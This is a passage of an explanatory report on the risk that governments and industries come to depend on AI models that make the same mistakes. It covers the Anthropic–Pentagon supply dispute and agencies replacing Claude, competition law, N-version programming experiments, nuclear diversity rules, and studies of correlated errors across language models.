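Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The California court suspended them on 26 March and ruled in August that they were unlawful, partly because they punished Anthropic for criticising the government. It accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers. The federal appeals court in Washington, which handled the designation under the other law, refused to suspend it in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)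 quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in Claude's continued use.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request. For now, it appears that under the rulings Anthropic cannot sell to the Pentagon but can serve other agencies, and that defence contractors may use Claude except in their Pentagon work. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, described the same position in April.

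AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep a private veto over lawful operations. A buyer with several suppliers can respond to such a veto by switching to another, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But since January the Pentagon has required the "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts, so it now chooses only among developers that accept that condition.

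### How users replaced Claude

Agencies stopped using Claude quickly. According to the California court, GSA immediately removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) blocked access the same day, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. Staff who use a model to draft text or answer questions can usually switch to another one. Jamison (2026) reports in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that OPM had four AI tools available by September. Some of these tools could use the same developer's model.

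Removing Claude was harder where it was built into other systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove it. The health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it may not have had a full list of where it used the model. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told teams to pause agency-funded work that relied on Claude. Trade associations told the court that the ban had thrown contractors' workflows into disarray and that some would have to re-engineer their products. One company with a Food and Drug Administration contract switched to a rival model.

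Signing a replacement was much faster than removing the old model. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A developer without security clearance could take far longer to become an alternative for classified work, since Anthropic's clearance took 18 months.

The phase-out was an easier test of whether Claude could be replaced than a sudden outage would have been. Claude kept working throughout, and Anthropic could not alter or shut down the copies on Pentagon systems. After four weeks, the injunction meant that civilian agencies no longer had to switch. A bank whose supplier failed overnight would have none of these advantages. The court's account does not include a measure of how well the replacements performed. News reports in April said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Anthropic's newer Mythos model,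 so rival models may not have been good enough for some tasks.

The episode cannot show whether Claude and its replacements make the same mistakes. When an agency switches models, its staff may notice new errors, but errors that both models make won't change the results. A switch between very similar models will look smoother than one between models that err differently. The Pentagon may already have the material to compare models directly. Before it approves a new version of Claude, it and the cloud companies test the model on prompts that imitate real work. If it tests other developers' models on the same prompts, it could check how often the models fail on the same ones.

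### Replacements and second opinions

*AI in Government* (prue, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, urges governments to use a portfolio of models and to cross-check important analyses between them. It cites a Pentagon policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two factories to be able to make each critical military chip. That precedent supports buying from several suppliers for continuity, but it supports cross-checking less well. The second factory's chips were useful because they worked like the originals, and a flaw in a shared design could have affected both.

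AI buyers face a similar trade-off. A backup is easiest to adopt if it responds just like the main model, because the agency can keep its instructions, software and staff habits. But a second opinion is most useful from a model that makes different mistakes, so an agency may want one model as a backup and another as a checker. The essay also warns that models from different developers could still fail together.

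Suppose the benefits agency must approve or deny 100,000 claims. Its better model is wrong on 5% of them and its second model on 8%. Suppose also that staff always decide correctly when they review a claim. The agency could use the models in several ways.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Claims that staff must review |
|---|---|---|
| Better model decides everything | 5,000 | 0 |
| Each model decides half | 6,500 | 0 |
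| Both check every claim and err independently | 400 | 12,200 |
| Both check every claim, and the second repeats all the first one's errors | 5,000 | 3,000 |

In the last two rows, staff review only the claims on which the models disagree. If the models' errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of claims, and staff do not review these. If the second model repeats all the first one's errors, the agency pays for a second model and 3,000 reviews without preventing any errors. Splitting the claims between the models raises the number of errors, but a claimant whom one model wrongly rejects might win an appeal that the other model handles, an advantage the table does not show.

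Besides getting second opinions, the government can bargain over prices when it buys from several developers. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (Robles, 2026) reports the savings from OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates discounts for the whole government. The figure does not isolate the effect of competition between AI developers, because OneGov also covers ordinary software. Large discounts can also create new dependence. In M-25-22, OMB suggests that agencies favour suppliers without bulk pricing or exclusive discounts, which encourage customers to concentrate their spending on one company.

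Continuity may be the strongest argument for buying from several developers. An agency that has already tested and approved a second model can keep working if an outage, a price dispute or a political decision makes the first unavailable. The new GSA clause lets the government suspend a model at any time, which gives agencies another reason to have a replacement ready.

As with banks, each additional supplier costs money to monitor and secure. Under M-25-22, an agency has to test each system as far as is practical and keep monitoring it, and it must repeat some of this work when a supplier releases a new version. Staff also have to learn how each model tends to fail.

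### Foreign models and the size of the pool

A security rule can reduce the number of models agencies can choose from, and federal buying rules already tend to do this. In M-25-22, OMB tells agencies to maximise their use of American AI. GSA's first draft of its AI clause combined requirements for portable data with a ban on AI components that non-US companies make or control, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others later objected that open-source AI might be excluded, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final clause does not pass the foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Models with only public weights are not exempt.

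Excluding a model that might contain a hidden backdoor and keeping a varied pool of models are both reasonable public aims, but here they conflict. How much diversity the government would lose depends on how the excluded model errs. Four equally accurate American models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 1.6. Adding an equally accurate foreign model with the same correlation raises it only to about 1.7. If the fifth model's errors were instead independent of the others, the variance of the average would be (5 + 12 × 0.5) / 25 = 0.44 times that of a single model, for an effective number of about 2.3. Excluding the fifth model would therefore reduce diversity very little in the first case and a good deal in the second, and which case applies cannot be determined from the developer's nationality.

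Open-weight models also help with continuity, because an agency can keep running a downloaded copy on its own machines if the developer withdraws its service. If the rules kept foreign open-weight models out, American ones could preserve this benefit. They would replace the lost variety in behaviour only if their mistakes differed from those of the models agencies already buy.

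## Competition law as a route to diverse models

A government that buys from several developers can only choose among those that exist, and competition law can affect how many there are. Competition law includes rules against abusing a dominant position, the review of mergers, and newer laws that place duties on very large technology companies in advance of any abuse. If customers rely on one model because one company has too much power, restraining that company might also reduce monoculture.

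### Concentration from chips to applications

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), two US law professors, divide the AI industry into four layers, each of which depends on the ones below it:

- **Chips:** Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits.
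- **Cloud computing:** Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud dominate. Building data centres is extremely expensive, and so is leaving a cloud company. Some businesses said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to move.
- **Models:** Training takes a great deal of data and computing power. A model that keeps learning from its users can also pull ahead of later rivals, because it gets the most relevant data first.
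- **Applications:** Many companies compete here, but most of them rent a developer's model or adapt an open one.

Narechania and Sitaraman expected only one or a few foundation models to emerge for each type of application in many fields. That looks too pessimistic for general-purpose text models, which several developers now sell, but it could still happen in specialised fields such as medical diagnosis.

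They warn that if a field has only one or two models and these are flawed, "every application built on those models will suffer from those flaws". They imagine a diagnostic model, trained on bad data, whose plausible but wrong answers lead doctors everywhere to prescribe the wrong treatment. Regulators or competitors might normally catch the error, but in a pandemic, when perhaps only one company could supply such a model in time, the error could be catastrophic.

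Competition could make models better or make them different, and these changes have very different effects on shared errors. In the earlier lending example, independent errors cut a creditworthy applicant's chance of being refused by all five banks from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. If the banks still shared one model but competition halved its error rate, the chance would fall only to 1 in 20. Narechania and Sitaraman mostly argue that competition makes models better, because a company that dominates a field such as cancer diagnosis has little reason to spend money on accuracy. They add that competition may not cure problems such as bias.

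They also doubt that open models will solve the problem. These models still run on the same few companies' chips and clouds, and some licences restrict large competitors. Llama 3.1's licence, for instance, requires Meta's approval for applications with more than 700 million users.

### The proposed remedies

Narechania and Sitaraman think that ordinary antitrust lawsuits would be too slow and that US courts have made them hard to win. For example, a plaintiff who accuses a company of selling below cost to destroy a rival must also show that the company could probably recoup its losses later. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules that shape the market in advance, many of them borrowed from the regulation of railways, telephones and other utilities. The last column of the table is an estimate of how each proposal might affect monoculture.

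| Proposal | What it would do | Possible effect on model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial policy | Direct chip subsidies to new companies as well as market leaders | Small and indirect |
| Structural separation | Stop cloud companies from also selling models or applications | More independent developers survive |
| Equal access and price rules | Make companies serve all customers on similar terms | More developers, perhaps using the same data |
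| Common interface | Let software switch easily between developers' models | Easier to leave a flawed model, but also to join the most popular one |
| Shared training | Have competing applications improve one model together | Less diversity |
| Public options | Offer government-run computing and public data | More developers, some with aims other than profit |
| Cooperatives | Let users own a cloud service or govern a model | Possibly a model built for different aims |

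Shared training is the proposal that conflicts most with diversity. It would use federated learning, in which many participants train one model while each keeps its own data. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest it so that no company gains an advantage from being the only one to learn from its users. It could work well for that purpose, but five loan-software companies that trained one model together would misjudge the same freelancers, even if they competed fiercely on price.

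### What authorities have done

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has made diversity an explicit aim. In September 2023 it proposed principles for the foundation model market, including "sustained diversity of business models, including both open and closed". The final version, from April 2024, refers to diversity "of models and model types", according to Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models*. The later wording is closer to behavioural diversity, but an open model and a closed one could satisfy it and still make the same mistakes.

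The CMA's *Update Paper* also calls for "genuine diversity and choice" in the models used for any given purpose. This resembles polyculture, since it concerns the models the banks use for lending as well as those developers offer. The CMA wants to achieve it through "sharp-edged competition", both from independent companies and between the largest ones. The principles are a guide for the market and do not require any bank to choose a model different from its competitors'.

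On 8 December 2026, the EU made Amazon and Microsoft the first "gatekeepers" for cloud computing under its Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA places duties on gatekeepers, which are large companies that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft decision in October, and the final decision came slightly later than planned.

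Neither AWS nor Azure met the DMA's usual numerical tests, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies mostly sell to businesses, so their individual users are hard to count, as Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*. The Commission investigated the two services for just over a year and based its decision on other evidence. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, they are the EU's two largest cloud services, their proprietary features make switching difficult, and their large investments in AI reinforce their position.

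Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. They must let customers switch between software services on their clouds and continuously access their data so that they can move it elsewhere. They may not favour their own products. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat breaches. A bank that runs its software on Azure might then find it easier to use a model that Microsoft does not sell. But Kirkwood notes that few of the DMA's other provisions suit cloud computing, and the Commission is still investigating how well the law fits the sector. The decision also places no duties on AI developers as such.

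A US court has extended remedies for a search monopoly to generative AI. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search. In September 2025 he barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser, Assistant or Gemini app, partly to stop it from extending its dominance to generative AI. He did not order Google to sell Chrome, but he did order it to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, which may include AI companies.

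These two remedies could affect diversity in opposite ways. Without exclusive contracts, phone makers are freer to offer assistants from different developers. But assistants that look up facts in the same index tend to find the same pages, so a false claim on a prominent page could mislead all of them.

### From more competitors to more varied behaviour

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. It is 1 for a monopoly and 0.1 for ten companies of equal size. If an authority split a monopoly into ten equal developers, the index would fall by 90%, but the effective number of models would rise only from 1 to 1.8 if the ten models' errors had a correlation of 0.5. It would stay at 1 if each new company kept a copy of the old model.

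*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) gives a reason to expect that competitors would become less similar. In its mathematical model, producers use AI tools to create content such as advertisements or images. Each kind of content has a value, and producers who make the same kind reduce each other's earnings, so a producer gains most from content that is both valuable and different from what others make.

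Monoculture arises in the model because it assumes that a user's prompts can make a tool's answers more or less varied but cannot change which answers the tool ranks above others. Two users of the same tool therefore tend to get similar results even if they word their requests differently.

Raghavan illustrates this with two producers and two kinds of content, worth 3 and 2. If both producers choose the same kind, they split its value. Let p be the chance that each chooses the more valuable kind. A producer who chooses it earns 3 if the other does not and 1.5 if the other does, or 3 × (1 − p/2) on average. The less valuable kind earns 2 × (1 − (1 − p)/2) on average. Neither producer can gain by changing course when these are equal:

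3 × (1 − p/2) = 2 × (1 − (1 − p)/2)

The solution is p = 0.8. The average total value that customers receive would be highest at p = 0.6.

| Situation | Chance of choosing the more valuable kind | Chance that both choose the same kind | Average value to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers ignore each other | 100% | 100% | 3.0 |
| Producers compete | 80% | 68% | 3.6 |
| Shared strategy that is best for society | 60% | 52% | 3.8 |

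Raghavan proves that variety increases with the number of competitors and with the penalty for duplication, but that competing producers are generally less varied than would be best for society. A producer who moves to the less popular kind leaves more customers for the others, but earns nothing from that benefit.

This result complicates the antimonopoly argument. A single company that owned both producers would have each make a different kind of content and collect the full value of 5. Independent companies crowd into the popular kind because each wants a share of its value. Competition produces more variety than indifference does, but a sensible monopolist might sometimes produce even more.

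### When being different pays

Raghavan tested his predictions with the word game Scattergories, in which players name something that begins with a given letter and fits a category. In his main simulations, players who gave the same valid answer shared the point. With a single player, Meta's Llama 3.1 was the best of six small models, giving a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5. But with more players, a clear majority would choose Phi-3.5, because it could produce a wider range of valid answers. For every pair of models, both kept some users once there were enough players.

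Switching models changed the answers much more than rewording the prompt did. Raghavan also had four image generators make app icons from descriptions, and the icon closest to a target image won each round. The generator that was best on average did not take the whole market, and the icons became more varied as more producers competed.

These results are encouraging for advertising, art and other markets that reward novelty. Raghavan limits his prediction to cases in which producers lose something by being alike. For example, teachers who use AI to write homework problems have no reason to vary them if other teachers' problems do not affect their own. That would change if some teachers published their solutions online and the problems were similar enough for students to copy the answers.

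Many decisions that raise concerns about monoculture are more like the first case. A benefits agency does not compete for claimants, and a bank wants the correct income from a payslip whether or not other banks get the same figure. In some settings, matching others is even an advantage, since a manager who makes the same mistake as everyone else may escape blame.

Lending falls somewhere in between. If four banks wrongly refuse freelancers, the fifth can win those customers with a model that judges them correctly. That rewards the bank for being different, but it may never discover the opportunity, because it learns only whether the people it accepted repaid. If every bank's past data excludes the same freelancers, none has much evidence that those freelancers would repay.

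The word game also rewards a different kind of variety from the one these banks need. Players gain from valid answers that others don't give, but an invalid answer scores nothing even if no one else gives it. A developer therefore gains nothing from making unusual mistakes. It can gain from being right where its rivals are wrong, but only if customers can tell. Being right in those cases would reduce joint failures.

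### Pressures towards likeness

Several features of AI development discourage developers from making their models different. One is that developers advertise scores on the same benchmarks, which usually test each model separately. Suppose the leading model fails 100 of 1,000 questions. One new model fails the same 100 and another fails a different 100. Both new models score 90%, so they rank equally, though only the second would help a customer catch the leader's mistakes. Raghavan suggests testing models jointly, because a distinctive model can be valuable even if it scores lower alone.

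Developers also train their models on much of the same data. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that much of GPT-3's training text came from public archives that anyone can download. Exclusive data can make a model more distinctive. Google, for example, made a deal for access to a hospital group's patient records and bought the fitness company Fitbit for $2.1 billion, partly for health data. Narechania and Sitaraman see exclusive data as a barrier to new companies and want more public data. Raghavan's results suggest that data is especially valuable when rivals lack it. A rule that opened such data to every developer would make it easier to enter the market but remove one reason for their models to differ.

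A newcomer can also copy the leader through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. This is much cheaper than starting from scratch. In 2023, researchers at Stanford made a model called Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. Distillation adds a competitor to the market, but the new model may reproduce the old one's mistakes as well as its abilities.

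Common interfaces could add to the pressure on developers to make their models alike. Narechania and Sitaraman want customers to be able to switch their software to another developer's model with little effort. A developer trying to win those customers would have reason to make its model respond much like the leader's, so that their existing instructions still work. A common interface could still be worthwhile, since it would help a great deal in an outage.

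### Keeping alternatives alive

A defender of competition can accept all this and still argue that several similar models are better than one. If two models each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second would accept 45% of the people whom the first wrongly refuses. But it would wrongly refuse just as many whom the first accepts, so applicants benefit mainly if different banks use the two models, or if a bank switches once it learns of a serious flaw in its model.

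The reply also concerns future models. A company whose model is similar today could build a different one later, perhaps after a scandal creates demand for it, but only if it has not gone bankrupt or sold itself to the leader. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that some consolidation is practically irreversible, so waiting for proof that today's models differ may mean acting too late. This is a good reason to block a harmful merger even between developers whose models are alike, but it does not show that the models' behaviour will diverge without further pressure.

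Researchers could estimate how much competition contributes to variety by giving new and old models the same unpublished questions and tracking their error correlation as developers enter the market. If competition creates variety, a new developer's model should overlap less in its errors with the leader's current model than the leader's next model does. If the pressures towards similarity are stronger, the correlation could stay the same or increase even as the number of developers rises.

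The DMA will allow another test once its duties for cloud companies apply in mid-2027. Researchers could check whether banks that use AWS or Azure start to choose a wider range of models, and whether applicants whom one bank wrongly refuses do better at the next. They would need a comparison group, because models and lending policies will change for other reasons too. Researchers could also study what happens when a serious flaw in a popular model becomes public. Competition provides real protection if customers switch within weeks to models without the flaw, even if the models were alike in most other ways, but it doesn't protect them if the replacements have the same flaw.

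## Required diversity before AI: program versions, reactors and operating systems

Software engineers studied whether separately built products share the same flaws long before there were AI models to compare. They studied this in N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program. All N versions run on the same input, and a voting mechanism picks the majority answer. If the teams make different mistakes, the correct versions outvote the faulty one.

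The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea of writing multiple versions of a program to 1978. The practice later remained in use mainly in safety-critical systems, partly because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Now that language models have made code cheap, people have started to experiment with it again.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

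Supporters of the technique usually assumed that the versions would fail independently. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a billion uses. Each version could then be less reliable than a single program would need to be, and someone suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

The best-known test of the assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students each write a program to decide from radar readings whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. All of them worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.

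Each program first had to pass 200 random trial cases. Every program got a different set, so that the trials would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together.

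To test whether chance could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson used the 27 failure rates to calculate P, the probability that two or more independent programs fail on the same input. Over n inputs, the number of joint failures K should be close to nP. The distance between them, in standard deviations, is

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The actual value was 100.51.

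In a first analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so attending the same university did not explain the faults. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in pure mathematics but can fail on a computer with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means they do.

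Voting still made the results much more reliable. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, and a group of three failed on about 40. If their errors had been independent, a group of three would have failed on about 1. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

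### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, that the trials were too short, and that the six-page specification left little room for different designs. Avizienis and colleagues ran their own experiment with six programming languages and a stricter process, and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

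In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They had deliberately kept their specification short and left out any advice on how to solve the problem. The rival experiment's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which made the programs more alike.

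They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently. In their experiment, many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, but affected the same inputs. Someone comparing the code line by line could easily have missed the connection.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* later confirmed the result. In that study, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

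The critics had a fair point about scale, because the programs were only a few hundred lines long and students had written them. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested, and agreed that professionals might produce different results, though not necessarily fewer joint failures. The experiments show that writing programs separately is not enough evidence that their errors are independent, but they don't measure how much errors overlap in large commercial systems.

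### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offer an explanation that requires no contact between the teams. Some inputs are hard for nearly everyone. They define an input's difficulty as the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it.

Suppose there are only two inputs, which occur equally often: an easy one on which no program fails, and a hard one on which 20% of programs fail. A randomly chosen program then fails 10% of the time. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on the hard input 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and that input comes up half the time, so they fail together 2% of the time. If their failures were independent, the rate would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The actual rate is higher because if one program fails, the input must be the hard one, which raises the other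 program's chance of failing from 10% to 20%.

In general, the joint failure rate of two programs is

(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

In this example, that is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so separately written programs will almost always fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Likewise, in the earlier lending example, if irregular income is inherently hard to judge, five AI developers that share no data or methods could still produce models that misjudge the same freelancers.

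Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a system would need. In one example, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000 on average. A majority vote among five independent versions would reduce this to less than one in a billion, but when some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17 versions. If more than half of all programs would get an input wrong, adding versions makes the vote more likely to produce the wrong answer.

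### Making the differences deliberate

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input can then be hard for one method and easy for another. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, the joint failure rate of their programs is

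(average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the two-input example, suppose method A produces the failure rates above and method B reverses them. Every program still fails 10% of the time on average.

| Pair of programs | Both fail on first input | Both fail on second input | Joint failure rate |
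|---|---|---|---|
| Both use method A | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| All inputs equally difficult | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One uses A, the other B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deliberate differences can therefore do better than independence in theory, but there is little evidence that they do in practice. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 27 programs and a negative one in another, rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted the errors.

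Using different methods should help on average if they are equally reliable, even without a negative correlation. But managers rarely know which inputs each method handles badly. If the second method is much less reliable than the first, a mixed pair may fail together more often than two programs that both use the better method.

Using different methods also helps less reliably when the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Suppose three programs each fail on two of 20 inputs. The first fails on inputs 1 and 2, the second on 2 and 3, and the third on 1 and 3. At least one program is right on every input, but the majority is wrong on inputs 1, 2 and 3, so the vote fails on 15% of inputs while each program fails on 10%.

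Aircraft makers disagreed about whether the technique was worth using. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320, though the aircraft's safety certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, which would otherwise end up in every version.

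### Diversity rules for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required some forms of diversity for decades to guard against common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together for the same reason. A reactor may have four separate channels that can each trigger a shutdown, but if all four run the same program, a single software fault could disable them all.

The design criteria for US reactors date from 1971. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains that they require designers to use techniques such as "functional diversity or diversity in component design and principles of operation" as far as practical. Functional diversity means protecting the reactor in more than one way, for example by monitoring both temperature and pressure. Another criterion requires two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction. The two must have different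 design principles, and one must use control rods. Buying the same design from two manufacturers would not satisfy the criteria, because they concern how the systems work.

In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy for digital safety systems. A company that wants to install one must assume that a common-cause failure occurs during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. Under the original policy, if the failure could disable a safety function, the company had to provide a "diverse means" of performing that function or a different function. It also had to document why the same failure was unlikely to affect the diverse means.

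The NRC accepts several kinds of diverse backup. The backup can be an automatic system or, if there is enough time to act, an operator using separate controls. It doesn't have to meet the standards for safety equipment if it is reliable enough for the job, and a shutdown system that the plant already has may qualify. The control room must normally have displays and manual controls that would still work if the digital system failed.

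Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners on behalf of NRC staff to relax the policy in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. He argued that digital design and risk analysis had matured enough to allow other ways of dealing with common-cause failure. The commissioners agreed in May 2023. Under NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, a company may now show that it can reasonably prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the failure would add little risk. It must provide a diverse means only if the risk is significant and its other measures are inadequate.

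The commissioners went further than the staff had proposed. Dorman wanted to keep the requirement for separate manual controls largely as it was, but the final policy lets companies propose an alternative if the plant would be just as safe.

The relaxed policy still depends on judgements that are hard to check. Dorman acknowledged that there was too little experience to estimate the probability of a common-cause failure in a digital system, so companies must assume a cautiously high one when they calculate the risk. The NRC also has a method for scoring a system's diversity, but it warns its reviewers that nobody has benchmarked the method and that a score alone cannot justify a design.

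The NRC's approach would suit AI in some respects. A bank could start from a particular failure, such as a model that misjudges irregular income, and look for a check that is unlikely to fail in the same way. A simple program that averages twelve months of deposits might be a better check than a second language model, even if it were less accurate overall. But the NRC assesses each plant separately, and assessing banks one at a time would not stop them all from choosing the same model and check.

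### The Microsoft monoculture

In September 2003 the security specialist Dan Geer and six co-authors published *CyberInsecurity*, a paper on the dominance of Microsoft's Windows operating system. A worm called Blaster had spread through a flaw in Windows the month before. *CyberInsecurity* argued that attackers could use one such flaw against most of the world's desktop computers, and that Microsoft made it hard for customers to leave by tying its products closely together.

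"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. It also called for Microsoft to offer its most popular programs, such as Office, on other operating systems. This would help organisations meet the limit, since they can adopt a second operating system more easily if their documents and software work on both.

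The paper drew strong criticism. Critics could easily dismiss it as lobbying because a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors had released it. Geer's employer, the security company @stake, had Microsoft as a client and promptly announced that he no longer worked there. Another security specialist, Marcus Ranum, wrote an essay rejecting the monoculture argument.

A 50% limit would have had practical drawbacks too. Staff would have had to maintain and secure two systems, and an attacker who only needed to break into one computer could have chosen the weaker system. If a hospital used one system at its reception desk and the other in its laboratory, a failure of either could delay patients. The limit would work better if each department used both systems and could keep working with half of its computers. If the two systems shared any software, a flaw in it could affect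 both.

The CrowdStrike outage on 19 July 2024 shows how hard it is to choose what to limit. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The crashed computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, so a 50% limit on CrowdStrike's share of the world's computers would not have prevented the outage. It was so disruptive because many of CrowdStrike's customers provide essential services.

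The faulty update was only for Windows, so Mac and Linux computers with Falcon kept working. An airline that bought all its security software from CrowdStrike could have kept half its check-in desks open by running them on Linux. If all the desks had run Windows, they would have failed even if the airline had bought Falcon from two different resellers.

Regulators would face the same choice of what to count in a rule on AI models. Requiring different training data or a different type of model would be closer to Littlewood and Miller's approach than requiring two developers, though the two models could still tend to fail on the same cases. A more direct rule would limit how often the models may fail together on cases like those they will handle.

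## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Language models from different developers often make the same mistakes, much as Knight and Leveson's 27 separately written programs did. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. They used three sets of data:

- answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models
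- answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford University
- ratings that 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI gave to 1,800 pairs of a resume and a job description

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer.

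Two models that both answer a question wrong would sometimes choose the same wrong option by chance. A HELM question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, but some have as few as three. The probability of a chance match on a question with k options is 1/(k − 1), which averages 0.127 across the leaderboard.

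| Leaderboard | Agreement expected by chance | Actual average | Pairs of models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 0.127 | 0.423 | 100% |
| HELM | 0.333 | 0.60 | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, apparently because Meta built one on the other. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A bank that bought text-unicorn and Palmyra would in effect have been using one model from two suppliers.

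The measure doesn't show how often two models are both wrong, and it is useless for yes-or-no decisions, where two wrong answers always match. For the resumes, Kim and colleagues used the 450 pairs that had human ratings. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences across models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, since a human rating that is too harsh makes both models look too generous.

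### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to the pair's agreement, with the other features held constant. In the table, "more accurate" means one standard deviation above the average model. The resume column shows correlations.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
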